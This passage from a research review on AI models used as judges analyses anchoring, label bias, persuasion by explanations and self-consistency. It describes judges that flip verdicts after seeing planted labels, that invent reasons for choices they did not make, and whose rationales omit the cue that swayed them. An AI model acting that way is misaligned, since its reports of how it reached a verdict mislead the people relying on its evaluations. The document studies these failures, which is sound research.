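An earlier score can also make a judge more accurate. When the note contained the score that human specialists had given, accuracy rose in all seven combinations of model and prompt that Preiss and Yang selected. For the largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, it rose from 64 to 84 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B in the main setting, it rose only from 49 to 55 percent. With the note, this smaller model corrected 69 of its 150 wrong scores, but it also gave wrong scores in 51 cases that it had scored correctly without the note. A pull toward the number in the note can't explain those 51 errors, because that number was the correct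 score.

Li and colleagues gave judges a reference answer with a score attached, to compare with the answer they were grading. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give scores similar to it. With a full-mark reference, this tendency largely disappeared and agreement with human graders was highest. But Li and colleagues had models write each reference to fit its score, so the lower-scored references were also worse texts. The judges may have been responding to the quality of the reference as much as to its score.

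Sometimes the visible score is for a different question about the same text. If a prompt requires several scores, the judge can see its first score while writing the second. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that scores for a summary's consistency varied with the coherence score the judge had just given. This could be because coherent summaries also tend to be more consistent, so the researchers also changed the order of the criteria. They concluded that earlier scores influence later ones.

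Developers may want a visible score to act as an anchor. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, put one scored example of a different item in the prompt to steady the judge's use of the scale. The example raised accuracy in picking the best of four answers by one or two percentage points, but the gain disappeared when they averaged eight scores per answer. The judge saw the same example with all four answers, so a pull that shifted every score equally would not have changed which answer won. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against anchoring.

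### When the earlier verdict is a category

A judge that sorts messages into categories can only keep its category or change it, not drift by a few tenths of a point. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on this kind of task, using the 441 human-labelled compliance messages mentioned earlier, which fall into three categories. They split the messages by whether the original classifier had been right.

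The classifier had mislabeled 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62 percent of these errors (48 messages) in the blind condition, 22.97 percent with only a revision note, and 11.26 percent (25 messages) when it saw the classifier's wrong label. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this as blocking 48 percent of error corrections. That is the relative fall from the blind condition, and the absolute drop was 10.36 percentage points. GPT-4.1 left most of the errors uncorrected even in the blind condition, where it gave 66 percent of the messages the same wrong label as the classifier. That figure rose to 82 percent when it saw the classifier's label.

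For each of the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers presented one of the two wrong categories as the earlier label. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.26 percent in the blind condition to 68.49 percent. It had been right about 167 of them in the blind condition, and it changed 17 of those verdicts (10.18 percent) to the assigned wrong label. A verdict that is correct in the blind condition but wrong when the cue appears is called a harmful flip. With only 17 cases, the 10.18 percent rate is a rough estimate, with a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 15 percent.

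Comparison with the human labels shows that the earlier verdict made GPT-4.1 less accurate. The numerical results are harder to interpret in this respect, because a lower score on a story might be a fairer one. The revision note made almost no difference to the error corrections, so being told about an earlier round wasn't enough to produce the fall. But the prior-label prompt also changed other parts of the metadata, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label either.

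The experiment also showed the judge only wrong labels, which makes any influence look harmful. Across both groups, GPT-4.1 judged 215 of the 441 messages correctly in the blind condition, and the classifier had labeled 219 correctly. The labels were about as reliable as GPT-4.1's own reading, so it would have been reasonable for a judge given this information to put some weight on them. In the real system about half the labels are right, and seeing those might have corrected some of GPT-4.1's 52 errors in the second group. Without a condition that shows correct labels, a company can't use the test to determine whether hiding the labels would make its system more accurate overall.

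### Asking the judge again

A judge may also change its verdict just because someone asks it to look again. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured this by having seven judges decide separately whether short programs were correct, then decide again. In different versions of the second round, the judges saw the others' verdicts with excerpts of reasoning, the verdicts alone, random verdicts with stock justifications, or only a request for a second careful look.

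At first, the judges agreed unanimously on 43.2 percent of the 280 programs that could be compared across all versions. This rose to 83.6 percent when they judged again without seeing the other verdicts, and to about 90 percent when they saw the real verdicts without reasons. Most of the increase therefore occurred without the other verdicts. The 280 programs were easier than average, because Shu dropped any program on which a judge gave an unreadable reply, and the judges tended to disagree about those programs.

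This problem matters for studies that compare a judge's first verdict with its second. Kapetanovic and colleagues partly avoid it, because they use separate calls for their conditions and no judge revises its own answer. But they tell the judge in the prompt that the text is a revision, which may encourage a stricter or more careful reading even when the score has no influence.

Shu also reports that 89.5 percent of the verdicts that changed after the judge saw random labels moved toward the majority label. This is weaker evidence that the judge followed the labels than it appears, because each random label had an 0.82 probability of being "correct". With six such labels, the majority is "correct" about 92 percent of the time and "incorrect" about 1 percent of the time, and the rest are ties. A judge that only became more lenient on a second look would produce almost the same figure.

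Showing judges the real verdicts raised unanimity by about six points more than a second look alone. Some of that increase may be reasonable, since the verdicts came from judges that had examined the same program. Including up to 400 characters of each judge's reasoning raised unanimity by another 4.3 points.

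## Explanations the judge reads and explanations it writes

An earlier verdict often comes with reasons, and the judge usually has to write its own. Reading the earlier reasons can change the judge's verdict, but the reasons it writes may not have influenced that verdict. Shu's judges saw excerpts of reasoning only together with other judges' verdicts, so it is hard to tell what effect the reasoning had alone. A cleaner test keeps the answer fixed and changes only the explanation beside it.

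### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, ran this test on 14 multimodal judges, models that take images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and labelled the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. Either "incorrect" label counted as a rejection. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, 96 of them wrong and 84 correct.

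Answers came with no explanation, with a plain justification that GPT-5.4 mini wrote afterwards, or with the chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) that it had produced along with the answer. The researchers also had it rewrite that reasoning to be more persuasive, using 41 techniques such as threats and expert endorsement. In every explanation, the model argued that the answer was correct, so each resembled a favourable earlier verdict with reasons attached. In one plain justification, for a chart of income per head, it wrote that Pakistan's line was lowest at the right-hand edge and Ethiopia's was just above it, so Ethiopia was second lowest.

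| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The 14 judges were already poor at the task, accepting on average more than half of the wrong answers when they were shown no explanation. Adding a plausible explanation lowered their average rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points.

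The persuasive versions did no better than the plain ones. Across the 41 techniques, Cai and colleagues found no correlation between how rhetorical a text was and how much it lowered rejections. But every persuasive text was a rewrite of the same chain of thought, with instructions to keep its evidence. The result therefore shows that rhetoric adds little to a given argument, but not how a better argument would affect rejections.

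To test whether any text in that position would have the same effect, the researchers also wrote an empty explanation. This was a fixed paragraph about spatial arrangement and salient features that could accompany any image and supported no particular answer. It made the judges slightly stricter. Explanations taken from a different question made all 14 judges stricter and raised their rejections of correct answers by 30.7 points. An explanation therefore makes a judge more lenient only if it fits the question and the answer.

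The contrast also appeared among wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when it saw no explanation. Judges accepted 36 to 39 percent of these when they came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10 percent when they came with the empty one.

The comparison with the empty explanation does not show whether the reasons themselves swayed the judge, because the plausible explanations also name the answer and present it as right, while the empty one does neither. A judge might be responding to the repeated endorsement. A paragraph that insisted on Ethiopia without giving any reason would test this. Two findings give some reason to take the possibility seriously. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a small model reread its own reasoning steps from problems it had solved correctly, and when a wrong final answer accompanied the steps, it tended to follow that answer.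 Cai and colleagues also found, in a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, that drawing a red box around the object named in the answer lowered rejections of wrong answers from 57.5 to 50.3 percent, even though the box gave no reason to think the object was the right one.

### A laxer standard or poorer discrimination

A judge that accepts more wrong answers may have become worse at telling right from wrong, or it may simply demand less before it accepts anything. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the two. It assumes that correct answers tend to look more correct to the judge than wrong ones do, and that the judge accepts any answer that looks correct enough to pass some threshold. Cai and colleagues calculate:

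discriminability d′ = z(W) − z(C)

criterion c = ½ [z(W) + z(C)]

W is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, and C is the share of correct answers it rejects. z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a laxer standard.

For the averages in the table, z(0.424) is −0.19 and z(0.233) is −0.73, so without explanations d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46. With plain justifications, d′ is 0.61 and c is −0.84, so the criterion fell considerably while discrimination hardly changed. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and then averaged them, with similar results. The criterion fell by 0.39 with plain justifications and by 0.45 with chains of thought, while d′ rose by 0.04 to 0.09, too little to distinguish from zero.

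Overall accuracy can hide such a change. Without explanations, Gemma 3-27B rejected 39 of the 96 wrong answers and accepted 56 of the 84 correct ones. With plain justifications, it rejected only 29 of the wrong answers but accepted 69 of the correct ones. Its accuracy rose from 52.8 to 54.4 percent, but it missed ten more wrong answers, which would make it less useful for catching errors.

In this experiment, the same model wrote an explanation for every answer, right or wrong, so having an explanation was no evidence that an answer was right. What the explanation said about the image could have been evidence, and a judge that checked it against the image should have told right answers from wrong ones better, but the average judge did not. The judges did use the images, since replacing them with blanks lowered d′ in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type.

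When the judges saw explanations, rejections of wrong answers fell by about 20 points among the eight open models and by 4 to 13 points among four of the six commercial ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers. With plain justifications, Luna's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 28.1 to 38.5 percent and it rejected fewer correct answers, so it got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, it became more lenient on the photograph questions.

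Cai and colleagues ran the commercial models with reasoning turned off or set low, which could have made them easier to sway. But when they asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers. The effect was largest when the answer and its explanation formed one continuous response, which is how a judge often receives them.

Knowing the right answer did not fully protect judges from persuasive explanations either. The judges answered 70 easy questions correctly 93.2 percent of the time. Persuasive explanations for deliberately wrong answers to these questions still reduced the judges' rejections of those answers from 84 to 77 percent.

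### Visible reasoning chains

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten judges mark answers to text-only questions as correct or incorrect. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that had led to it. The researchers concluded that reasoning misleads weak judges, while strong judges can partly use it as evidence.

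Their clearest example of both comes from Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. The answering model, Qwen3-8B, got only 23.2 percent of them right. Tu and colleagues give each kind of error as a share of all 500 answers. The table converts these figures into shares of the wrong and the correct answers, so they can be compared with those of Cai and colleagues. Each cell shows the figure without the reasoning and then with it.

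| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 58.2% → 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 74.0% → 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 63.4% → 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 75.8% → 84.0% |

Qwen3-8B became far too lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by eight points overall, but it also rejected 44 percent of the correct answers, up from 9 percent. By the formula above, its d′ fell from 1.88 to 1.59, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 1.49 to 1.40. Only 116 of the answers were correct, so these small falls could be due to chance, but neither judge shows any sign of discriminating better. Both became stricter, which improves the overall score on a set where three quarters of the answers were wrong.

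Results on other question sets fit this reading. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, DeepSeek-V3.1 again became stricter when shown the reasoning, and its share of right verdicts fell slightly, from 78.6 to 76.8 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 94 percent of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B's share of right verdicts on this set rose from 75.2 to 94.6 percent because, when shown the reasoning, it accepted 99 percent of the answers. The evidence that strong judges use reasoning to find errors is therefore weaker than it appears. All the judges, including the strong ones, also became more lenient when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, perhaps because its reasoning reads well even when it is wrong.

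Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. On a set where 44.8 percent of the answers were correct, putting the statements at the start cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6 to 18.4 percent and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4 to 1.0 percent. Putting them at the end lowered GPT-4o's rate less, to 39.2 percent. Making the statements false had no consistent further effect. GPT-4o accepted 13.4 percent of the answers when one opening statement was false and 23.4 percent when all four were.

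An irrelevant remark about the Earth's orbit has no bearing on whether the answer is correct. It might suggest that the model's reasoning was confused, which a judge could fairly take into account. But a judge that rejects 99 percent of answers when nearly half are correct is no longer assessing the answers.

The same paper tests whether models judge their own reasoning more leniently. Three Qwen3 models judged each answer immediately after giving it, so they could see that it was theirs. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4 percent of its own answers, compared with 61.7 percent when it acted as a separate judge with the reasoning visible. The figures for Qwen3-14B were 71.5 and 70.9 percent. Qwen3-32B accepted slightly fewer of its own answers, at 79.5 against 83.9 percent. Judging one's own answer therefore looked much like judging another model's. However, the reasoning was visible in both cases, and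 an effect of ownership might appear only when a model judges its own answer without seeing the reasoning, which the paper did not test.

### The judge's own earlier rationale

When a judge reviews an item again, the developer has to decide whether to show it its earlier rationale or only its verdict. No published study appears to have compared the two directly by having the judge decide afresh under each condition. Kumaran and colleagues showed models their earlier answer without reasons. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, had judges review their own earlier choices for bias, but also showed them only the choice.

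The closest test is in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which borrowed a method from research on choice blindness, people's failure to notice when an experimenter swaps the option they chose for another. Fifteen judges each compared 200 pairs of chatbot responses. After a judge had chosen, the next message calmly told the judge that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. The judge's first reply contained its choice and its reasons in one version of the test, and only the label of the chosen response in the other.

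When the judges could see their reasons, nine of the 15 accepted the false statement at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33.0 percent of the time. Removing the reasons significantly raised acceptance in four judges, including DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Acceptance fell in one judge, and six still corrected nearly every false statement. The abstract's description of blindness rising from near zero to over 50 percent without the reasoning fits DeepSeek-R1 but not the typical judge.

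An earlier rationale helps some judges keep to their verdict. It may commit them to the reasons they gave, or it may only be a longer and clearer record of which response they chose. The label alone also recorded that choice, yet DeepSeek-R1 contradicted it half the time. The experiment can't show whether a rationale makes a second verdict better or worse, because the judges were responding to a false claim about their choice, not making a new one.

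Two other results suggest that a model's own reasoning could strongly influence its later judgments. In a small test in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B answered 200 visual mathematics problems, then reasoned through them again with its earlier reasoning and answers still in the conversation. After one round it became almost certain of its answers but no more accurate. This looks like the double counting described earlier, but either the earlier answers or the earlier reasoning could be responsible, since the model saw both. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus wrote arguments against a verdict, they changed its own verdicts more often than other judges' verdicts, by 15 to 57 points in most conditions. If a model's own way of arguing is unusually persuasive to it, its earlier rationale might influence it more than another model's would. Nobody seems to have tested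 this with rationales that support the verdict.

### Labels and verdicts in the summary experiment

Wu's experiment also shows how easily a model can write reasons for a verdict it did not give. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 preferred response B because it steered the discussion toward practical steps, and called response A unhelpful. When told in the next message that it had preferred A, the model praised A as focused and clear and criticized B for going off on a tangent. People do this too. Wu showed 50 people the wrong response as their own choice in 200 trials, and they noticed in only 9 percent of the trials.

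Tapwal and colleagues measured this fault, rationalization bias in the reasons, across a set of judgments. They used 1,000 summaries, five small open models as judges, and the five label conditions described earlier: none, true, swapped, meaningless, and swapped then corrected. The judges almost always preferred a language model's summary to an extractive one, with or without labels. For most tests, the researchers therefore had one model write two paraphrases of the same summary, then labelled one as a language model's and the other as a traditional program's. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

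The basic measure of verdict shift is the increase in the share of verdicts for the side that the label favours, compared with the blind condition. The paper then divides this by all the increases:

label anchoring = D / (D + O + T)

D is the increase for the favoured side, O the increase for the opposite side, and T the increase in ties. A decrease counts as zero. Tapwal and colleagues treat the language-model label as the favourable one, so true labels favour summary 1 and swapped labels favour summary 2.

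With the plain prompt, which asks directly for a verdict and a short explanation, Llama-3.1-8B preferred summary 1 in 470 of 1,000 blind comparisons and in 860 of 1,000 with true labels. D is therefore 0.39, O and T are zero, and the ratio is 0.39/0.39, or 1.00.

The ratio does not measure the size of the shift. With the plain prompt the judges could have called ties but never did, so every gain for one side was a loss for the other, and the ratio could only be 1 or 0. A single changed verdict out of 1,000 would give 0.001/0.001, which is also 1.00. The paper reports "maximal" anchoring for all five judges under true labels, but this means only that each judge moved toward summary 1.

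The counts themselves are more informative. The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1 with the plain prompt, out of 1,000.

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
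| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

A judge that followed the labels would prefer summary 1 more often with true labels than with none, and less often with swapped labels. All five judges preferred it more often with either kind of label. Comparing the true and swapped columns shows that the labels' content accounted for 200 verdicts for Gemma, 100 for Llama, and none for the other three. Most of the change came from the presence of labels rather than their content. A fixed lean toward summary 1 that appears whenever the prompt contains labels would produce nearly this pattern.

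Randomizing the order of the summaries should have cancelled any preference for whichever came first, but only if the counts were kept by summary and not by position in the prompt. The paper is unclear on this.

The ratio also produces two opposite findings from the same lean toward summary 1. Llama moved toward that summary by 39 points under one set of labels and 29 under the other. Under true labels the ratio is 1.00, which the paper interprets as complete anchoring. Under swapped labels it is 0, because the labels did not favour summary 1, and the paper describes this as negligible anchoring.

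Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The counts imply shifts of 0.26 to 0.49 under swapped labels, but the appendix lists 0.21 to 0.25. For Gemma, two other figures in the paper imply a blind count of 491, not 540.

In another test, both summaries were the same text with different labels, and the judges called between 976 and 987 of 1,000 comparisons a tie. This suggests that a label alone does not decide the verdict when the texts are identical. However, the plain prompt produced no ties in the main conditions, so either identical texts are much easier to recognize as equal or this test used a different prompt.

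Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they give no confidence intervals. For an even split over 1,000 comparisons, the 95 percent margin of error is about three points either way, so sampling error cannot explain a 39-point shift, though it could explain the slight leans of Llama and Zephyr in the blind condition. A larger worry is that each judge ran once with one wording of the prompt, and another wording might produce a different lean.

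### Verdicts after the labels are corrected

In the last of the five conditions, a judge gives a verdict with the labels swapped and then sees the true labels. With the plain prompt, the judges changed between 76 and 85 percent of their verdicts. Whatever the cause, these changes are the opposite of confirming and defending an earlier verdict.

The counts don't support the paper's claim that the labels caused these changes. Mistral and Zephyr had preferred summary 1 in every comparison with swapped labels. The true labels also favour summary 1, so a judge that followed them would have kept its verdicts. But Mistral changed 76 percent of its verdicts and Zephyr changed 82 percent. If the other three judges also started from the counts in the table, at least two thirds of their changes must have been away from summary 1.

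A simpler explanation is that the judges reversed their answers because they took the correction as a sign of error. The experiment has no condition in which a judge looks again without a correction, and Shu's results show that a second look alone can change many verdicts.

### Did the reasons change?

To measure changes in the rationale, Tapwal and colleagues took the cases where a judge gave the same verdict with swapped labels as without labels, and compared its two explanations. They turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning as a direction in space, and calculated:

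drift = (1 − cos) / 2

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Two explanations with a cosine of 0.7 have a drift of 0.15.

The paper reports drift of about 0.75 to 0.81 and concludes that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. By the formula, this means cosines between −0.50 and −0.62. Values that negative are hard to believe, because two explanations of the same verdict on the same pair of summaries would share a topic and much of their wording. In tests where the researchers padded a summary or made its tone more confident, drift under the plain prompt is only 0.13 to 0.18, which implies ordinary cosines of 0.64 to 0.74.

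The plotted values are probably not the formula's results. If the researchers left out the division by two, the cosines were 0.19 to 0.25, which would still be a large change. If they plotted the cosine itself, drift was only about 0.10 to 0.13. They could also have plotted the share of explanations whose drift exceeds a chosen threshold, which they define as a separate measure and for which 75 to 81 percent would be a natural value. These readings range from light rewording to near-total rewriting, so the plotted values can't be used as evidence that labels changed the judges' reasons.

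Even a correct drift figure would need a baseline, because adding any harmless line to a prompt can change the wording of a reply. The experiment doesn't measure how large that change is.

The paper's other measure is the average degree to which explanations lean toward the label. Each explanation scores 1 if its embedding is closer to a description of the favoured label, 0 if it is closer to a description of the opposite label, and 0.5 if neither is closer. Mistral had the highest average, about 0.43, followed by Llama at 0.25 to 0.35, and the remaining judges were between 0 and 0.10. Chance would give 0.5, so even Mistral's explanations were more often closer to the opposite label's description. A low score could still hide an effect if the blind explanations scored even lower. Testing cue invariance requires a comparison with the blind condition, which this measure does not include.

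The experiment therefore provides evidence that adding labels can disrupt small judges' verdicts, but much less evidence that their verdicts or reasons follow the labels' content.

### How often judges mention the cue

A more direct check is to see whether the rationale mentions the cue. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this check on six judges, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. They attached a label to each text in a pair, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. The verdict shift is the difference between the two arrangements in how often the judge picked the first text. If the judge picked that text 65% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and 35% of the time when it was labeled 1950, the shift is 30 points.

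GPT-4o's verdicts on the factual questions shifted by a net 30 points toward newer dates. At least 30 of the 100 pairs therefore received a different verdict after the swap, yet none of GPT-4o's rationales mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on the creative texts, also without mentioning the date. For labels that named a text's source, such as "human" or "LLM", no judge mentioned the label in more than about 2 percent of its rationales.

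The two exceptions were Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, which mentioned the date in 46 and 57 percent of their rationales on the factual questions. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the cue did not eliminate its effect. On the creative texts, Gemma never mentioned the date and Qwen did so in only 5 percent of its rationales, although both models' verdicts shifted by about 30 points.

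Mentioning a date doesn't necessarily show bias, since it is defensible to prefer the newer answer to a scientific question because it may be more up to date. The absence of such mentions is more informative, but the reply format may have encouraged it, because judges had to keep their reasons concise and give them after their choice. At a minimum, someone who checked these rationales to find out whether dates affected the verdicts would have missed most of the effect.

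### Reasons written before the verdict

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges normally wrote a detailed explanation before giving a verdict. When told to give only the verdict, most became less consistent on the easier of two test sets. On the harder one, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly. Writing the reasons first therefore helps many judges stay consistent.

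A judge that writes out the evidence before its verdict may still give a verdict that doesn't follow from that evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines judges that could declare the evidence on a claim to be conflicting but often ruled for one side. In one version, the judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, and it could see this list when it gave its verdict. In most of the cases where it wrongly took a side, the list contained evidence for the other side.

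Yin and colleagues observed something similar when Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed choices it had made between a correct answer and a wrong one with invented citations. When it had picked the wrong answer and did not correct itself, it typically recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still called its original choice unbiased. Tapwal and colleagues propose making the judge commit to its evidence before it states a preference, but this could fail if the judge can overrule the evidence it recorded.

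## Showing or hiding a model's own earlier answer

A judge that reviews its own work usually sees its verdict, its reasons and the work together. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the verdict by deleting it and asking the question again. Kumaran and colleagues did this with factual questions that models answered with a single letter. Most of the models kept their first answer more often when they could see it, although seeing it gave them no new information. The same models gave far too much weight to an adviser who disagreed with them.

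### The two-turn experiment

In the first turn, a model answers a two-option question, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers set the wrong option 50 percent above or below the true figure so that the main model, Gemma 3 12B, would get about three quarters of the questions right.

The researchers do not ask the model how sure it is. They take the raw scores it gives to the letters "a" and "b" at the point where it writes its answer, and convert them into a confidence:

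confidence in a = exp(x_a / τ) / (exp(x_a / τ) + exp(x_b / τ))

Here x is a letter's raw score, and τ is a constant that makes the confidence less extreme when τ is above 1. Kumaran and colleagues set τ to 3.3 after testing Gemma on 40,000 other questions, so that answers with 80 percent confidence would be right about 80 percent of the time.

The second turn repeats the question, with the model's first answer either visible or replaced with "xx". A message then describes another model as trained on the same data and right 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 percent of the time. This adviser agrees with the first answer, disagrees with it, or has its own answer replaced with "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could give it whichever answer a condition required.

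A language model has access to its earlier answer only through its context window, so an experimenter can record its first answer and confidence, then ask again as if it had never replied. This control isn't possible with people, because someone who has just chosen an answer remembers choosing it even if the written answer is covered.

A change of mind here means that the final answer differs from the first, whether or not the model could see the first. When both answers appear as "xx", the model has no new information since the first turn. Any changes in that condition come from randomness in its output and small differences in the prompt, and they serve as the baseline.

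### What a visible answer did

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the advice opposed its first answer, the rates were 85.0 and 39.2 percent. Gemma never changed a visible answer unless the advice opposed it, but judging by the published averages, it changed a hidden answer about 12 percent of the time when the advice was blank.

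Showing the answer therefore removed the ordinary variation between runs. A developer who measured only consistency would see this as an improvement, even though the answer was no better supported than before.

Confidence in the first answer also rose, by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, after allowing for the advice. This is the choice-supportive bias defined earlier. Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's final confidence with the value Bayes' rule gives, based on the model's starting confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. The table shows how far Gemma's confidence was above or below that ideal on average.

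| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agreeing | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposing | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The top row is the clearest evidence of the bias. Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right when its own earlier answer was hidden, but 21 points too high when that answer was shown.

In the bottom row, where an adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence was on average 30 points too low when its first answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was shown. Gemma's bias toward its own answer offset its overreaction to the advice. These are signed averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel within each cell. Still, a developer who hides a judge's earlier verdict but leaves someone else's objection in the prompt may replace one error with a larger one.

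### Too much weight on opposing advice

With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule when the adviser disagreed, and 1.095 times as far when the adviser agreed. For example, if the model is 80 percent sure and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63 percent. If it fell 2.58 times as far, it would drop to 37 percent and the model would switch answers.

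When the answer was visible, the researchers subtracted the average boost from seeing it before calculating the ratio for opposing advice. The ratio was 2.0, so the overreaction did not depend on hiding the answer.

The confidence level at which Gemma stopped switching is easier to interpret than these ratios. An ideal reasoner would switch only if its confidence was below the adviser's accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues measured the confidence level below which Gemma switched more than half the time when its answer was hidden.

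| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On a two-option question, an adviser with 50 percent accuracy is no better than a coin toss. Gemma had this information in its prompt but still usually changed answers in which it had 70 percent confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is especially sensitive to contradiction. They distinguish this from sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user or adviser, which they would expect to inflate the effect of agreeing advice as well. The ratios are weaker evidence for this than they look, because confidence cannot exceed 100 percent. A model that is 80 percent sure should rise to 90 percent when an adviser with 70 percent accuracy agrees. Rising to complete certainty would give a ratio of only 1.9, while falling to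 zero after opposing advice would give 4.75. In the hidden condition, the adviser's letter was also the only answer in view, so a model that gave that letter too much weight would produce a similar asymmetry. Under either explanation, the switching points show that Gemma followed opposing advice too readily.

The number of correct final answers would not have shown whether Gemma weighed the advice well. The opposing adviser always picked the option Gemma had not chosen, so it was wrong whenever Gemma had been right, regardless of the accuracy stated in the prompt. A model that believed the stated accuracy and reasoned correctly from it would therefore have become less accurate.

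Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found a related overreaction in a task where the right answer is certain. Many models abandoned a correct answer when only one of the two reasons for it was withdrawn. Ten open models had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate B has both, and the next message withdraws B's priority, but B is still correct because of the score. All ten models chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they gave the right answer 46.7 percent of the time when that answer had not changed, and 93.1 percent of the time when a different candidate should now win.

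Writing a short explanation first raised the 46.7 percent to 74.5 percent. Park and colleagues also blocked the direct flow of information from the model's earlier answer to the last token of the prompt. Accuracy in the unchanged cases moved by less than one percentage point. This suggests the visible answer had little to do with the errors, although information from it could still have reached the last token through other parts of the prompt.

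### Copying, missing knowledge and ownership

In a test by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma reread the question when it could see its earlier answer, rather than just copying the letter. They asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, and in one condition they replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5 percent of these planted wrong answers, compared with 8.8 percent of its own right answers.

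That rules out copying as the whole explanation, but Gemma still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers on a trivial task. The figure averages over all kinds of advice, some of which may have supported the planted answer. Copying might also matter more when the question is hard, because the model then has less reason to reject the answer it is shown.

Another possible explanation is that Gemma gives more weight to text in its prompt than to facts it has to recall from training. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes, so that the evidence was there as well as the answer. Gemma changed its answer in 33.2 percent of cases when its first answer was hidden and 17.2 percent when it was visible. This 16-point gap is slightly smaller than the 19-point gap in the main experiment. The main text reports no significant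 difference between the two, while a figure caption in the supplement calls the new bias significantly lower. Either way, most of the effect remained. This version is also closer to judging, where the work and the rubric are usually in the prompt.

In the most important control for rationalization bias, the prompt attributed Gemma's first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer in 31.3 percent of cases when it was hidden and 33.2 percent when it was visible, a difference that could be due to chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency, since seeing the answer did not make Gemma more likely to keep it when it was attributed to another model.

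However, the new prompt changed more than the name. The other model's accuracy was described as unknown, while the main prompt included no such description of Gemma's own answer. The new prompt also introduced two other models, one that had given the first answer and one that gave the advice. Gemma might have ignored the first answer because the prompt cast doubt on it, or because the prompt included a percentage for the adviser but not for the other model.

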